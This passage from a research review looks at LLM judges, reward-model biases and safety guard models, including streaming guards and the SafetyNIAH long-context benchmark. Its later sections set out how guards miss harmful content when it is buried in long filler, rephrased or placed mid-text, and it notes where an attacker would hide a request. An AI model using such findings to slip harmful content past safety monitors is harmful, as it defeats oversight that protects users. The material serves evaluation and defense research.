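The repair did little visible harm to the judge's performance, though 20,000 extra NO labels could have made it too strict. The 7B Master-RM's kappa with human graders was 0.90, against 0.91 for Multi-sub RM. It did slightly worse on VerifyBench (94.5% against 95.0%) and slightly better on the harder version (84.4% against 82.5%).

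A fixed list of ten responses is still an easier test than training, in which a model keeps changing its responses to increase its reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that scores on fixed test data can't show whether a bias is gone or has moved to another feature of the responses. They recommend also checking the responses a model produces after being optimised against the repaired reward. For Master-RM, that would mean using it to repeat the training run that collapsed and reading the model's responses.

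### Judges released in 2026

All the judges in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. A search found no published false acceptance rates on blank or one-token responses for models released in 2026, so it is unclear whether current models still accept a colon.

The available results for newer judges concern ordinary answers. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that, with its basic prompt, accuracy was 94.8% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 96.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 100% for GPT-5.5. It also reports leniency scores of 100% for Gemini's 13 errors and 12.5% for Claude's 8. These scores may mean that all of Gemini's errors were wrong answers it accepted, while only one of Claude's was. If so, recent judges with similar accuracy still err in opposite directions, and the lenient ones seem more likely to accept an empty response.

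*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of how to predict which weaknesses in a judge a model will exploit during training, includes the 2026 model Qwen3.6-35B among its judges. It reports accuracies between 93% and 99% for its six other judges on a balanced set of right and wrong responses. Such accuracies are little evidence of how a judge scores blank responses, given how well Qwen2.5-72B did on ordinary answers.

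A judge's design may matter more than its age. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which simple patterns fooled up to 77.9% of the time those judges that write out a verdict, while judges that output a score directly, as standard reward models do, remained robust.

### Every token as a one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough study of reward models on very short responses, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They tested ten open reward models with high scores on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Four were based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", had it score every token in its vocabulary as a complete response, and ranked the tokens by score.

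Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama's has about 128,000. They include parts of words, emoji, bits of code and whitespace, so most of the responses made no sense as answers. The search covers every token, so the top-ranked one is the best possible one-token response under that model, with no sampling error.

Raw scores can't be compared between models. One model averaged −30.4 and another 16.6, as we'd expect when the training formula constrains only the differences between a model's own scores. In all ten models, though, most tokens had low scores and a few had much higher ones.

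Two small models from the same developer produced sharply different rankings. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest largely to words for violence and abuse, along with slurs. The one based on Llama ranked "freedom" first, and the bottom of its list was mostly code, such as ".assertFalse".

The researchers compared the models with people using about 1.8 million choices among some 7,500 items from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, two rankings put a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs in the same order.

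Reward models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs of items (mean Kendall's τ of 0.55) and with people on about 65% (mean τ of 0.29). Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. Agreement with people was weakest among the 100 items that people ranked lowest, where τ was 0.08, little better than chance.

The researchers also used prompts asking for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. Many tokens scored badly on both, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both, so the reward models did not treat the prompts as opposites. When the prompt asked for the best or greatest thing, most models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, although only five of the ten models showed the reversal clearly.

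Developers usually ask people which response is better, not which is worse. Christian and colleagues see a risk for safety training in this framing, because it may leave a reward model less sensitive to differences among bad responses.

The models tended to score common words higher than rare ones. This effect was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". One explanation is that positive words are more common in English. After controlling for how positive each word was, the effect was significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". The evidence for a general preference for common words is therefore mixed, and it is strongest for "worst".

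The reward models gave some of their lowest scores to the names of groups of people. The small Llama model ranked a neutral word for gay people second from last in its whole vocabulary, below almost all the code fragments. Visitors to EloEverything ranked "Black people" around 200th, but the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average.

The researchers suggest that these names appear disproportionately often in the rejected responses of the training data because offensive responses mention them. Dixon and colleagues found the same mechanism in toxicity classifiers. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the website's visitors aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and compared items in pairs. The name of a group is also an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, though that can't explain why it ranks below scraps of code.

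This study shows that reward models with similar benchmark results can score very short responses very differently. It doesn't show that they overrate empty responses as Zhao's judges did. "Love" is a complete answer to a prompt that asks for one word, and the small Llama model mostly scored meaningless code near the bottom, as it should. The study compared single tokens only with one another, so we don't know whether a colon would outscore a mediocre paragraph. Many reward models also give higher scores to longer responses, which would count against a colon.

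### Preferences inherited from pretraining

A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced some of this disagreement to the language models that developers build reward models from. The researchers used the same ten reward models and increased the number of prompts from three to 54. They scored words from a psychological dictionary of "agency" (individual achievement, as in "success") and "communion" (relationships, as in "friends").

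Reward models based on Llama ranked agency words higher than those based on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for negative prompts. The differences were medium-sized, with averages 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d).

The researchers then looked for the same difference in the underlying language models. Any two language models define an implicit reward, namely the one that would turn the first model into the second through training:

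$$r_{1\to2}(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to response $y$ after prompt $x$, $\beta$ sets the scale, and $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect comparisons. The formula can produce extreme values for meaningless tokens. Suppose one model gives a scrap of code a probability of $10^{-12}$ and the other gives it $10^{-8}$. Both models would almost never write it, but the logarithm of the ratio is about 9.2, compared with about 1.8 for a word whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.6.

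To correct this, the researchers multiplied the difference in logarithms by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

The scrap of code now scores almost zero, and the word scores about 0.63. With this measure, the token that most distinguished a small Llama model from a small Gemma model was "Freedom". "Love" was second from the bottom of the list, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models the researchers tried, and the gap generally grew with model size. The small models already differed in agency and communion words before any instruction training.

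Finally, they trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs, and even then reward models based on Qwen still differed from both of the others.

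These results suggest that when a reward model extrapolates to one-word responses, its scores depend partly on what the base model already associates with each word. The same should hold for a blank or a colon, but nobody has traced their scores in this way.

### Do safety judges make the same mistake?

The judges and reward models above grade correctness or preference. The nearest equivalent in safety is a judge that grades whether a chatbot complied with a harmful request. Researchers use such judges to evaluate jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

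In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight general language models grade the same responses to 900 jailbreak prompts as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. One set of responses included seven blanks, but the results did not use any grader's own judgment of them. For six graders, the software labelled the blanks gibberish before calling the model. For the other two, a rule counted them as refusals because the chatbot had refused in its hidden reasoning before producing nothing. The choice of label changed the share of non-refusals by at most 0.8 percentage points, a small effect that still shows an unstated rule for blanks can change a published safety figure.

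Incoherent responses caused more trouble. In the same set, 100 of the prompts used encoded or scrambled text, and many of the replies were garbled. Different graders counted between 49 and 100 of these replies as something other than a refusal. Bin Safi attributes the spread to graders having no suitable label for failed decoding.

The study mainly found that small graders missed compliance, the opposite of Zhao's finding. In a second set of 900 responses, the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 128 as compliant, while Llama-3.1-8B labelled none. Llama classed most of those 128 as evasion, apparently because the harmful content was wrapped in fiction or a historical account. Its verdicts still matched the reference on 78% of the set because most of the responses were clear refusals. In Zhao's tests, a slightly older Llama of the same size had accepted 77% of worthless answers. A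 model's bias towards YES in one grading task evidently doesn't carry over to another with different labels.

A closer parallel comes from Souly and colleagues (2024), whose work Bin Safi summarises. They found that crude evaluation methods overstate the success of "empty jailbreaks", giving credit to responses in which the chatbot doesn't refuse but doesn't provide anything useful either. Wording can also distort verdicts on refusals. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found that apologetic phrasing could skew a safety judge's preferences by up to 98%.

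Some recent evaluations give the judge a separate label for empty or garbled responses. The judge in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) can answer "indeterminate" if a response is empty, corrupt or full of stray symbols. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) has one label for gibberish and another for gibberish with harmful elements. With these labels, a judge doesn't have to call a blank response "safe" or "harmful", but it could still misapply them, just as Zhao's judges did not follow the instruction to reject incomplete solutions.

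If a safety judge does mishandle blank replies, it may well call them harmful rather than safe. Zhao's judges had a reference answer, and some of them probably compared it with their own solution and ignored the response. A safety judge usually has no reference answer, but it does have the user's request, and if it bases its verdict on that, it will call a blank reply to a harmful question harmful. For a guard model this is a false alarm, and in a jailbreak study it inflates the attack's success rate. Blank replies to a mix of harmful and harmless requests would test this.

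## Can a classifier judge a response from its first words?

Zhao and colleagues trained their judges to reject opening sentences, because an opening contains no answer yet. Safety guards often have to judge openings too, because most chatbots display a response while the language model is still writing it. A guard that waits for the end may judge the response after the user has read it. The operator could hold back the whole response until the guard has checked it, but then the user has to wait. A streaming guard scores the response as it is written, so the software can stop it partway through if the score gets too high.

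*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on an open streaming guard, describes a response that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" and could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. A streaming guard can therefore make two errors that don't arise with complete responses. It can stop a response that would have stayed safe, or stop a harmful one after the user has seen the harmful part.

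### Two ways to label a prefix

To train a streaming guard, developers need labels for prefixes, but most datasets label only complete responses. One solution is to give every prefix the label of the complete response, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers. *Predict, Don't React* objects that this marks words like "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they begin an unsafe response.

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, is trained on labels that stay "safe" until the first harmful token. The developers find that token with two checks. First, several language models continue the response from each position, and the full-response version of Qwen3Guard labels the results. A position passes if at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or controversial. Second, a large language model judges the prefix alone, without predicting what comes next.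 The first token that passes both checks gets the unsafe label, and so does every token after it. The second check is necessary because language models sometimes continue a harmless opening with harmful text, and the first check would then flag the opening.

StreamGuard, the guard in *Predict, Don't React*, learns from the results of the sampling directly, much as ProbGuard does. For a prompt $x$ and a prefix $y_{\le t}$, the training target is

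$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} O\big(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\|\, \tilde{y}^{(m)}\big)$$

Here $\tilde{y}^{(m)}$ is a sampled continuation, $\|$ joins it to the prefix, and $O$ is a safety judge's score between 0 and 1 for the completed text. The main version uses 16 continuations, four from each of four language models. Only the final token of a response gets the label of the response itself.

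Suppose a user asks how to make an illegal drug, and the response so far is "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". If 14 of 16 continuations (87.5%) turn into a procedure, the prefix passes Qwen's first check. It fails the second because the words so far contain no information about how to make the drug. The label for Qwen3Guard-Stream is therefore "safe", while the target for StreamGuard is 0.875 (if the judge scores each harmful continuation 1 and each safe one 0). If the user had asked about aspirin and all the continuations were harmless, both methods would label the same words safe.

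The first method checks whether the response is already harmful, and the second predicts whether it is likely to become harmful. That prediction depends on which model writes the continuations. When the researchers sampled continuations only from Llama 3 8B, the resulting guard stopped 93.8% of harmful responses on time, compared with 85.9% when they used only Qwen2.5 7B. Using the highest score among the continuations instead of the average raised the share stopped on time from 92.6% to 95.1%, but it also raised the false alarm rate on the harmless responses in XSTest from 4.5% to 6.8%.

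Human annotators marked the first harmful sentence in each of 813 harmful responses. The largest StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of the responses by the end of that sentence and missed 4.9%. The corresponding Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 89.9% by the same point and missed 7.9%, with nearly the same false alarm rate on XSTest. The Qwen team used a stricter measure on these responses and found that the first alarm fell inside the marked sentence about 86% of the time.

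However, the marked sentence was the first sentence in 91% of these responses. A guard that flagged every response at its second token, regardless of content, would always be on time and would hit the marked sentence about 91% of the time. The timing test is therefore not very informative without the separate test for false alarms.

Both guards raise an alarm only after two consecutive unsafe tokens. This prevents stray alarms, but a harmful one-token response can't trigger one. The English version of HaloGuard 2.0 can flag such a response because it also raises an alarm for a single token that scores at least 0.975. The multilingual version needs three consecutive unsafe tokens, so it can't flag a response of one or two tokens.

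### How much of the response is enough?

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, tested how well classifiers trained on complete responses can judge just the beginning of a response. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and collected 41,944 prompt-response pairs. An LLM judge labelled a response harmful if it complied with a malicious intent. Two people also labelled 1,050 of the pairs, and the LLM and both people agreed on 90% of them.

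Only 1,535 pairs (3.66%) were harmful, although the source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts as malicious. Only 509 prompts led to a harmful response from at least one of the seven models, and 18 led to one from all seven. A guard that blocked every malicious prompt would mostly block exchanges that would have been safe.

The researchers trained five classifiers on complete responses and tested them on prefixes from 0% to 100% of the response, in steps of 10%. Their main measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold for flagging varies. A perfect classifier scores 1.0, and guessing scores about 0.036, the share of harmful items. AUPRC is stricter than AUROC when harmful items are rare, because even a low false alarm rate then means low precision.

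| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt alone | AUPRC, complete response | Prompt alone as a share of complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 6% |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 72% |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 55% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 65% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 71% |

With the first 30% of the response, the five classifiers reached about 85–95% of their AUPRC on complete responses. Four of them had already reached 55–72% from the prompt alone, so the opening words account for only part of this performance. For four of the five, most of the gain over the prompt alone came from the first 10% of the response. Llama Guard is better evidence that openings are informative, because its AUPRC was close to chance without a response, rose to about 0.78 with the first 30%, and reached 0.885 with the complete response.

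Mishra and colleagues say these curves may understate how well classifiers can judge prefixes, because the training data contained no prefixes and each classifier kept the threshold that gave the best F1 on complete responses. If a classifier gives short texts higher scores, that threshold is too low for short texts. Llama Guard, for example, flagged almost every pair when given none of the response. The fixed threshold affects only the precision, recall and F1 curves, since AUPRC covers every threshold.

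A classifier trained for early decisions may do better. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) introduces a dataset with a harm label for each token and a monitor trained on it. Mishra and colleagues report that this monitor reached a macro-F1 of at least 0.95 after about 18% of a response on average, though on different data.

The results may also overstate how well a live monitor would work. A response's final length isn't known while it is being generated, so a live monitor can't determine when 30% has passed. Mishra and colleagues tested each prefix length separately and never ran a monitor that checks repeatedly and stops at the first alarm. False alarms can add up over those repeated checks. Their definition of harm also makes early detection easier. If harm means complying with a malicious request, an opening such as "Sure! Here is how" or "I can't help with" often shows whether the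 response is harmful.

### Guards that stop too early

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared where guards intervene in a response with where the harmful text begins. They picked 300 responses in which the harmful part was easy to locate, and human annotators marked the harmful tokens. Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM-7B, the monitor from *From Judgment to Interference*, both systematically intervened before the first marked token and raised many more alarms near the start of the response than the human labels justified.

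The guards' early alarms were wrong according to their training labels, which mark the text before the harmful part as safe. But all 300 responses turned harmful, so the early alarms protected the reader. A guard trained to forecast harm, like StreamGuard, is supposed to raise an alarm before the harmful part. The experiment doesn't measure how often the guards stop responses that would have stayed safe.

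Fang and colleagues attribute premature alarms to sensitivity to individual keywords. They show examples in which Qwen3Guard-Stream raised an alarm too early when it received only the response, so the prompt can't have been the cause. But they chose the examples by hand and don't report how common such cases are.

Their own guard needs no token labels. The researchers start with a guard that judges complete responses and apply a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They then select the features, typically 32, that best separate unsafe from safe examples. The new guard stops a response when a weighted sum of these features exceeds a threshold at any token. Its alarms followed the human labels closely.

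It also averaged an F1 of 84.3 on three sets of responses, while the best other streaming guard averaged 77.0. Nearly all of this lead came from SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and no other streaming guard scored above 63.7. On BeaverTails it did worse than Qwen3Guard-Stream, scoring 81.2 against 84.6 for the middle-sized version.

### Checking one sentence at a time

A single token may carry too little meaning to judge. *PGuard* (2026), which describes another streaming guard, notes that risks usually appear across phrases or passages. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the response after each sentence. A buffer holds back each new sentence while the guard checks it and the language model writes the next one, so the user sees only text that has passed. These "sentences" average only about 10 tokens because the software also splits at commas.

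This arrangement adds little delay. In a simulation, each check took 36 milliseconds and, at generation speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, finished before the next sentence was ready. The total delay was then 36 milliseconds per response, compared with 576 if the language model had to pause for every check.

SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences, with an average false alarm rate of 7.4%. A safe response counted as a false alarm if the guard flagged it at any point. The last two columns below cover harmful responses.

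| Test set | Flagged within one sentence | Flagged within two | False alarm rate | Share of tokens read before the alarm | Tokens saved per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 76% | 84% | 7.9% | 27% | 64 |
| Safe-RLHF | 96% | 98% | 15.2% | 19% | 90 |
| XSTest | 90% | 92% | 4.6% | 7% | 253 |
| WildGuardTest | 83% | 89% | 4.5% | 5% | 451 |
| StreamSafe | 55% | 90% | 4.8% | 9% | 164 |

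The share of tokens read varies more than fivefold across the test sets, mostly because the responses differ in length. Combining the last two columns suggests that SentGuard typically stopped a response after about 20 tokens on every test set. A count of tokens or sentences may therefore describe early detection better than a percentage of the response.

Stopping harmful responses early would save few tokens in ordinary use. If 3.66% of responses were harmful, as in Mishra's data, saving 164 tokens on each harmful one would average about six tokens per response. The main benefit is that users see less harmful text.

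SentGuard also tests whether training on prefixes helps. A version of the guard trained only on complete responses flagged 54% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest after one sentence, and adding prefixes to the training data raised this to 83%. Yu and colleagues argue that the improvement isn't just the effect of a lower threshold, because it persisted at later sentences. But a guard that flagged more responses of every kind would show the same pattern, and they don't report the first version's false alarm rate.

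StreamSafe, the researchers' own test set, includes the reasoning that some models write before their answer. Three other guards, WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and the full-response version of Qwen3Guard, judged its complete responses well, with F1 scores between 91.8 and 95.4. But when they checked the same responses sentence by sentence, they raised false alarms on 45%, 59% and 45% of the safe ones, respectively. Qwen3Guard-Stream, whose training included token labels, did so on 13%. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) warns that a guard trained only on labels for complete text may also fail in the opposite way, classifying finished responses accurately but missing harm as it emerges.

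### Why the results differ

Mishra's classifiers did well on short prefixes, while Fang's results suggest that streaming guards react before they have evidence. The training and test data can explain much of this difference. In the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0, 141,599 of 144,721 harmful responses (98%) were harmful from the first token. A guard can do well on such data by judging only the prompt.

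Lenin and colleagues tested whether guards react to the prompt rather than the response, using matched pairs in which the same prompt has one safe and one harmful response. The guard trained on the first dataset handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They call these errors "prompt-driven" false alarms because the guard flags the response at or near the first token, whether it is a refusal, an educational answer or a harmful procedure. An early alarm from such a guard is usually right when the test data are structured like the training data, because most harmful responses there are harmful from the start.

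A classifier can easily recognise a refusal or an open agreement to help from the first words, provided that the response continues as it began. But some responses refuse and then explain how the thing "is generally done", and others begin with a long harmless introduction, which an attacker could also request. A classifier that has read only the first sentence cannot predict harm that depends on the tenth, unless the prompt makes that harm likely.

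Sensitive words in harmless sentences can also cause false alarms. Lenin and colleagues report them for "crack" as the name of a pastry and for "kill the lights", and Dixon and colleagues found similar errors in older toxicity classifiers. The next few words would often resolve the ambiguity, but a streaming guard has to score the text before they arrive. According to *FreoStream* (2026), this lack of later context leads guards to block sensitive but harmless content and also weakens their protection against jailbreaks.

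The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, includes a benchmark built around these cases. Some items have a safe introduction before the harmful part, others begin the same way but stay safe, and others pair a harmful request with a refusal. The report measures AUROC over tokens instead of whole responses. Two sizes of Qwen3Guard-Stream scored between 0.87 and 0.89 on the 210 manually checked items, compared with about 0.95 on the dataset from *From Judgment to Interference*. Part of the gap may come from the older dataset's labels, which the SingProbe team found noisy. The team's own guard, which reads the language model's activations, scored about 0.96 on both, so at least some streaming guards can detect harm that appears late in a response.

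Reasoning text is also hard to judge because it is informal and loosely structured. Qwen3Guard-Stream detected the harmful content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 samples that included a model's reasoning.

Better training data can correct some of these errors. Lenin and colleagues built a second set of 106,043 responses, in which about half of the harmful ones begin with safe text and every safe response has a harmful twin. They trained a copy of the guard on this set and averaged its weights with the original's. Average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. The gain may be smaller on other data, because they designed the new set partly around the guard's errors on those benchmarks, although they excluded the test items themselves.

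The twins were essential. When the researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding harmful twins, the false alarm rate halved but recall fell by 17 points. The guard had begun to treat whole topics as safe. When the safe and harmful twins came from different language models, the guard handled 88% of the matched pairs correctly, but its average F1 on the benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues think it had partly learned to recognise which model wrote each response.

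## How much harmful content do guard models miss as the input grows, and why?

The responses in the streaming tests are mostly a few hundred tokens long, and in many of them the harm begins in the first sentence. In a contract, a chat log or an attacker's long prompt, a single harmful passage may appear anywhere among thousands of harmless words. Chen and colleagues built the SafetyNIAH benchmark for this case. It is named after "needle in a haystack" tests, in which researchers hide one fact in a long text and ask a language model to find it.

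### A harmful passage among Wikipedia articles

The benchmark starts from about 15,200 passages, which are prompts and responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe" in 17 public safety datasets. Chen and colleagues added English Wikipedia text to each passage until the total reached one of eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. The passage sits at the start, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Each passage has two versions, one with random Wikipedia text and one with text on a related topic, which makes 30,400 test inputs. A guard model is right if its verdict on the whole input matches the passage's original label.

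To keep the filler harmless, the researchers discarded any Wikipedia text that at least one of several guard models labelled unsafe, so an "unsafe" verdict should be due to the passage. But the remaining text is text that guards readily label safe, so it may push verdicts towards "safe" more strongly than ordinary documents would.

Averaged over the study's 15 rows of results, unsafe recall fell by 50 points, from 73% at 256 words to 23% at 32,768. The rows come from 13 models, because two versions of Qwen3Guard each appear twice. The strict setting counts the "controversial" label as unsafe, and the loose one counts it as safe. These four models show how much guards differ:

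| Guard model | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | Safe recall, 256 words | Safe recall, 32,768 | Unreadable outputs, 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% | 39.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% | 0.0% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
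| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% | 6.5% |

At the longest setting, WildGuard flagged 2 of 2,200 harmful texts. Llama Guard 3 had already lost 28 points at 1,024 words. PolyGuard lost more than half of its 42 points in the last doubling, from 16,384 to 32,768 words. A guard's recall on short texts is a poor guide to its recall on long ones, since WildGuard had slightly higher recall than gpt-oss-safeguard on short texts.

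Recall sometimes rises as the text gets longer, although Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic. Recall for version 2 of NVIDIA's Nemotron guard fell from 64.4% to 17.1% at 4,096 words, then rose to 25.1% at 32,768. Recall for version 3 and Llama Guard 4 also rose between the last two lengths in the table, by 2.8 and 0.3 percentage points.

### Safe recall and unreadable outputs

Average safe recall changed by only 1.3 points. The study's results table shows a rise, but its text reports a fall. Safe recall rose in 11 of the table's 15 rows because the guards labeled more inputs safe, whether or not they were harmful. It fell in the other four rows, which had the most unreadable outputs.

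In this study, an unreadable output always counts as an error, so it lowers recall on both harmful and harmless texts. WildGuard's two recall figures and its overall unreadable rate of 39.7% imply that between 37% and 69% of its outputs on harmful texts were unreadable. Nearly all its other outputs on those texts were "safe" verdicts. An application that blocks every input without a readable verdict would block 37% to 69% of the harmful texts instead of 0.1%, but it would also block 43% of the harmless ones.

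Parse failures matter a great deal for WildGuard and for version 3 of the Nemotron guard, which had 36% unreadable outputs. They don't explain the general decline, because the 11 rows with less than 0.3% unreadable outputs also lost an average of 50 points of unsafe recall.

A drift towards answering "safe" may explain more of the misses. At 256 words, Llama Guard 3 flagged 66.1% of the harmful texts and 7.9% of the harmless ones, a ratio of about eight to one. At 32,768 words it flagged 14.5% and 1.8%, about the same ratio. So it could still tell many harmful texts from harmless ones, but flagged far fewer of both. A lower threshold for flagging might recover some of the lost recall. How much depends on how far the scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap, which recall at a single threshold doesn't show.

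### Other kinds of filler

Wikipedia text is an unusual setting for a harmful request, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with real chatbot conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia. They used 800 passages and six of the guard models: Llama Guard 3, both Nemotron guards, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard in its strict setting, and YuFeng-XGuard. The first row below shows the average for the same six guards on the main benchmark, which has more passages.

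| Filler | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Fall in points | Share of initial recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 78.6% | 28.8% | 49.8 | 63% |
| Conversations | 68.7% | 27.3% | 41.3 | 60% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 38.7% | 33.0 | 46% |
| Code | 83.7% | 49.0% | 34.7 | 41% |

Recall fell with every type of filler, so the decline isn't specific to English encyclopedia articles. It was smaller in code and Chinese text, perhaps because a harmful passage in English stands out there. Conversations were harder even when the input was short. They consist of requests and answers, as most of the harmful passages do, so a guard has to pick the harmful passage out of similar text.

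Topic similarity had the opposite effect. On the main benchmark, recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with related Wikipedia text than with random text for every model except gpt-oss-safeguard. Chen and colleagues suggest that text on the same subject keeps the guard sensitive to the risk. For example, a harmful question about poisons may be easier to detect among articles on toxicology than among articles on railways.

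The passage's position made a much larger difference. Guards caught harmful prompts more often at the start or end of the text than at the three positions in between, and the gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. For responses, the gap grew from almost nothing to 18 points, and the start was the best position at every length. Ghorbanpour and Fraser similarly found that prompted general models did best with harmful sentences near the beginning. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the guards' templates, since a guard can locate a user's instructions from both ends of the message but relies mostly on safety cues at the beginning of an answer.

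At 32,768 words, recall for prompts with the passage at the end dropped from 55% to 31%. This may be partly because inputs of this length exceed some guards' context windows. An attacker who knows these results would put the request in the middle of a long text.

### A little filler can be enough

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) also found in an independent test that harmless documents changed verdicts. The test used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. Three versions of Llama Guard and two general gpt-oss models prompted to act as guards judged each of 6,795 harmful questions first by itself and then with five Wikipedia extracts.

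The extracts reversed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, ranging from 3% for the most stable guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4. About 72% of the reversals turned a correct "unsafe" into a wrong "safe", and the share of harmful questions the guards missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. On harmless questions, the guards changed about 14% of their verdicts, and two thirds of these changes corrected a false alarm. In both cases, the documents mostly moved verdicts towards "safe".

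Most of the effect appeared with a single extract. Increasing the number from one to ten made a clear difference for Llama Guard 4 but very little for Llama Guard 3 and the two gpt-oss models. Llama Guard 2, which the researchers tested with at most five extracts because of its short context window, was mildly sensitive to the number. Simple dilution doesn't explain this pattern, because ten times as much filler should then have a considerably larger effect. She and colleagues suggest that guards may associate encyclopedic text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the input becomes more complicated.

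Differences in design help reconcile the two sets of results. Ten extracts of about a thousand characters or more add up to perhaps two thousand words, well short of the lengths at which PolyGuard lost most of its recall. The software also put the extracts and the question in a standard template, which may have helped the guards find the question, whereas nothing marks the harmful passage in SafetyNIAH. Simply adding a harmless document could therefore shift a guard's verdict, and a much longer text could also hide the harmful passage.

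Both studies assembled their inputs artificially. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) instead used prompts that were already long. It found that the AUROC of a guard based on a language model's activations fell from 0.74 on short prompts to 0.55 on long ones.

### Separating dilution from length

In the main benchmark, a longer text always has a smaller harmful share, so the fall in recall could come from either the length or the share. Guards caught 74% of harmful prompts that made up at least half of the text and 32% of those that made up less than 0.5%, but the texts in the second group are also far longer, so sorting by harmful share does little to separate the two explanations.

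Chen and colleagues therefore made a control set of 8,800 inputs, each filled entirely with copies of the harmful passage, so the harmful share is 100% at every length. The figures below are averages over the 13 models, with Qwen3Guard in its strict setting.

| Text around the passage | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 |
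| Copies of the passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 |

Recall fell about a third as much with copies as with filler. If length alone caused the misses, the two drops should have been about the same. Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution is the main cause and that length has a smaller effect of its own.

The control clearly shows that guards can flag very long texts when the harm is everywhere. It is weaker evidence on how much damage length does, because the amount of harmful text also changes:

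$$\text{harmful words} = \text{harmful share} \times \text{total words}$$

No test can lengthen a text while holding both the amount and the share of harmful content fixed, because adding filler lowers the share and repeating the harmful passage raises the amount. A 100-word passage repeated to fill 32,768 words appears about 328 times, including at the start and the end, so the guard has many more chances to detect it. If the extra copies make detection easier, the 17.9 points understate the damage that length does.

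Repetition can help language models in other tasks. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), models answering without step-by-step reasoning did better in 47 of 70 tests when the prompt was given twice, and worse in none. A model normally processes each token using only the tokens before it, so with repetition it can process even the first words of the second copy using the full text. The control had higher recall than the filler test even at 256 words, where a short passage already repeats many times.

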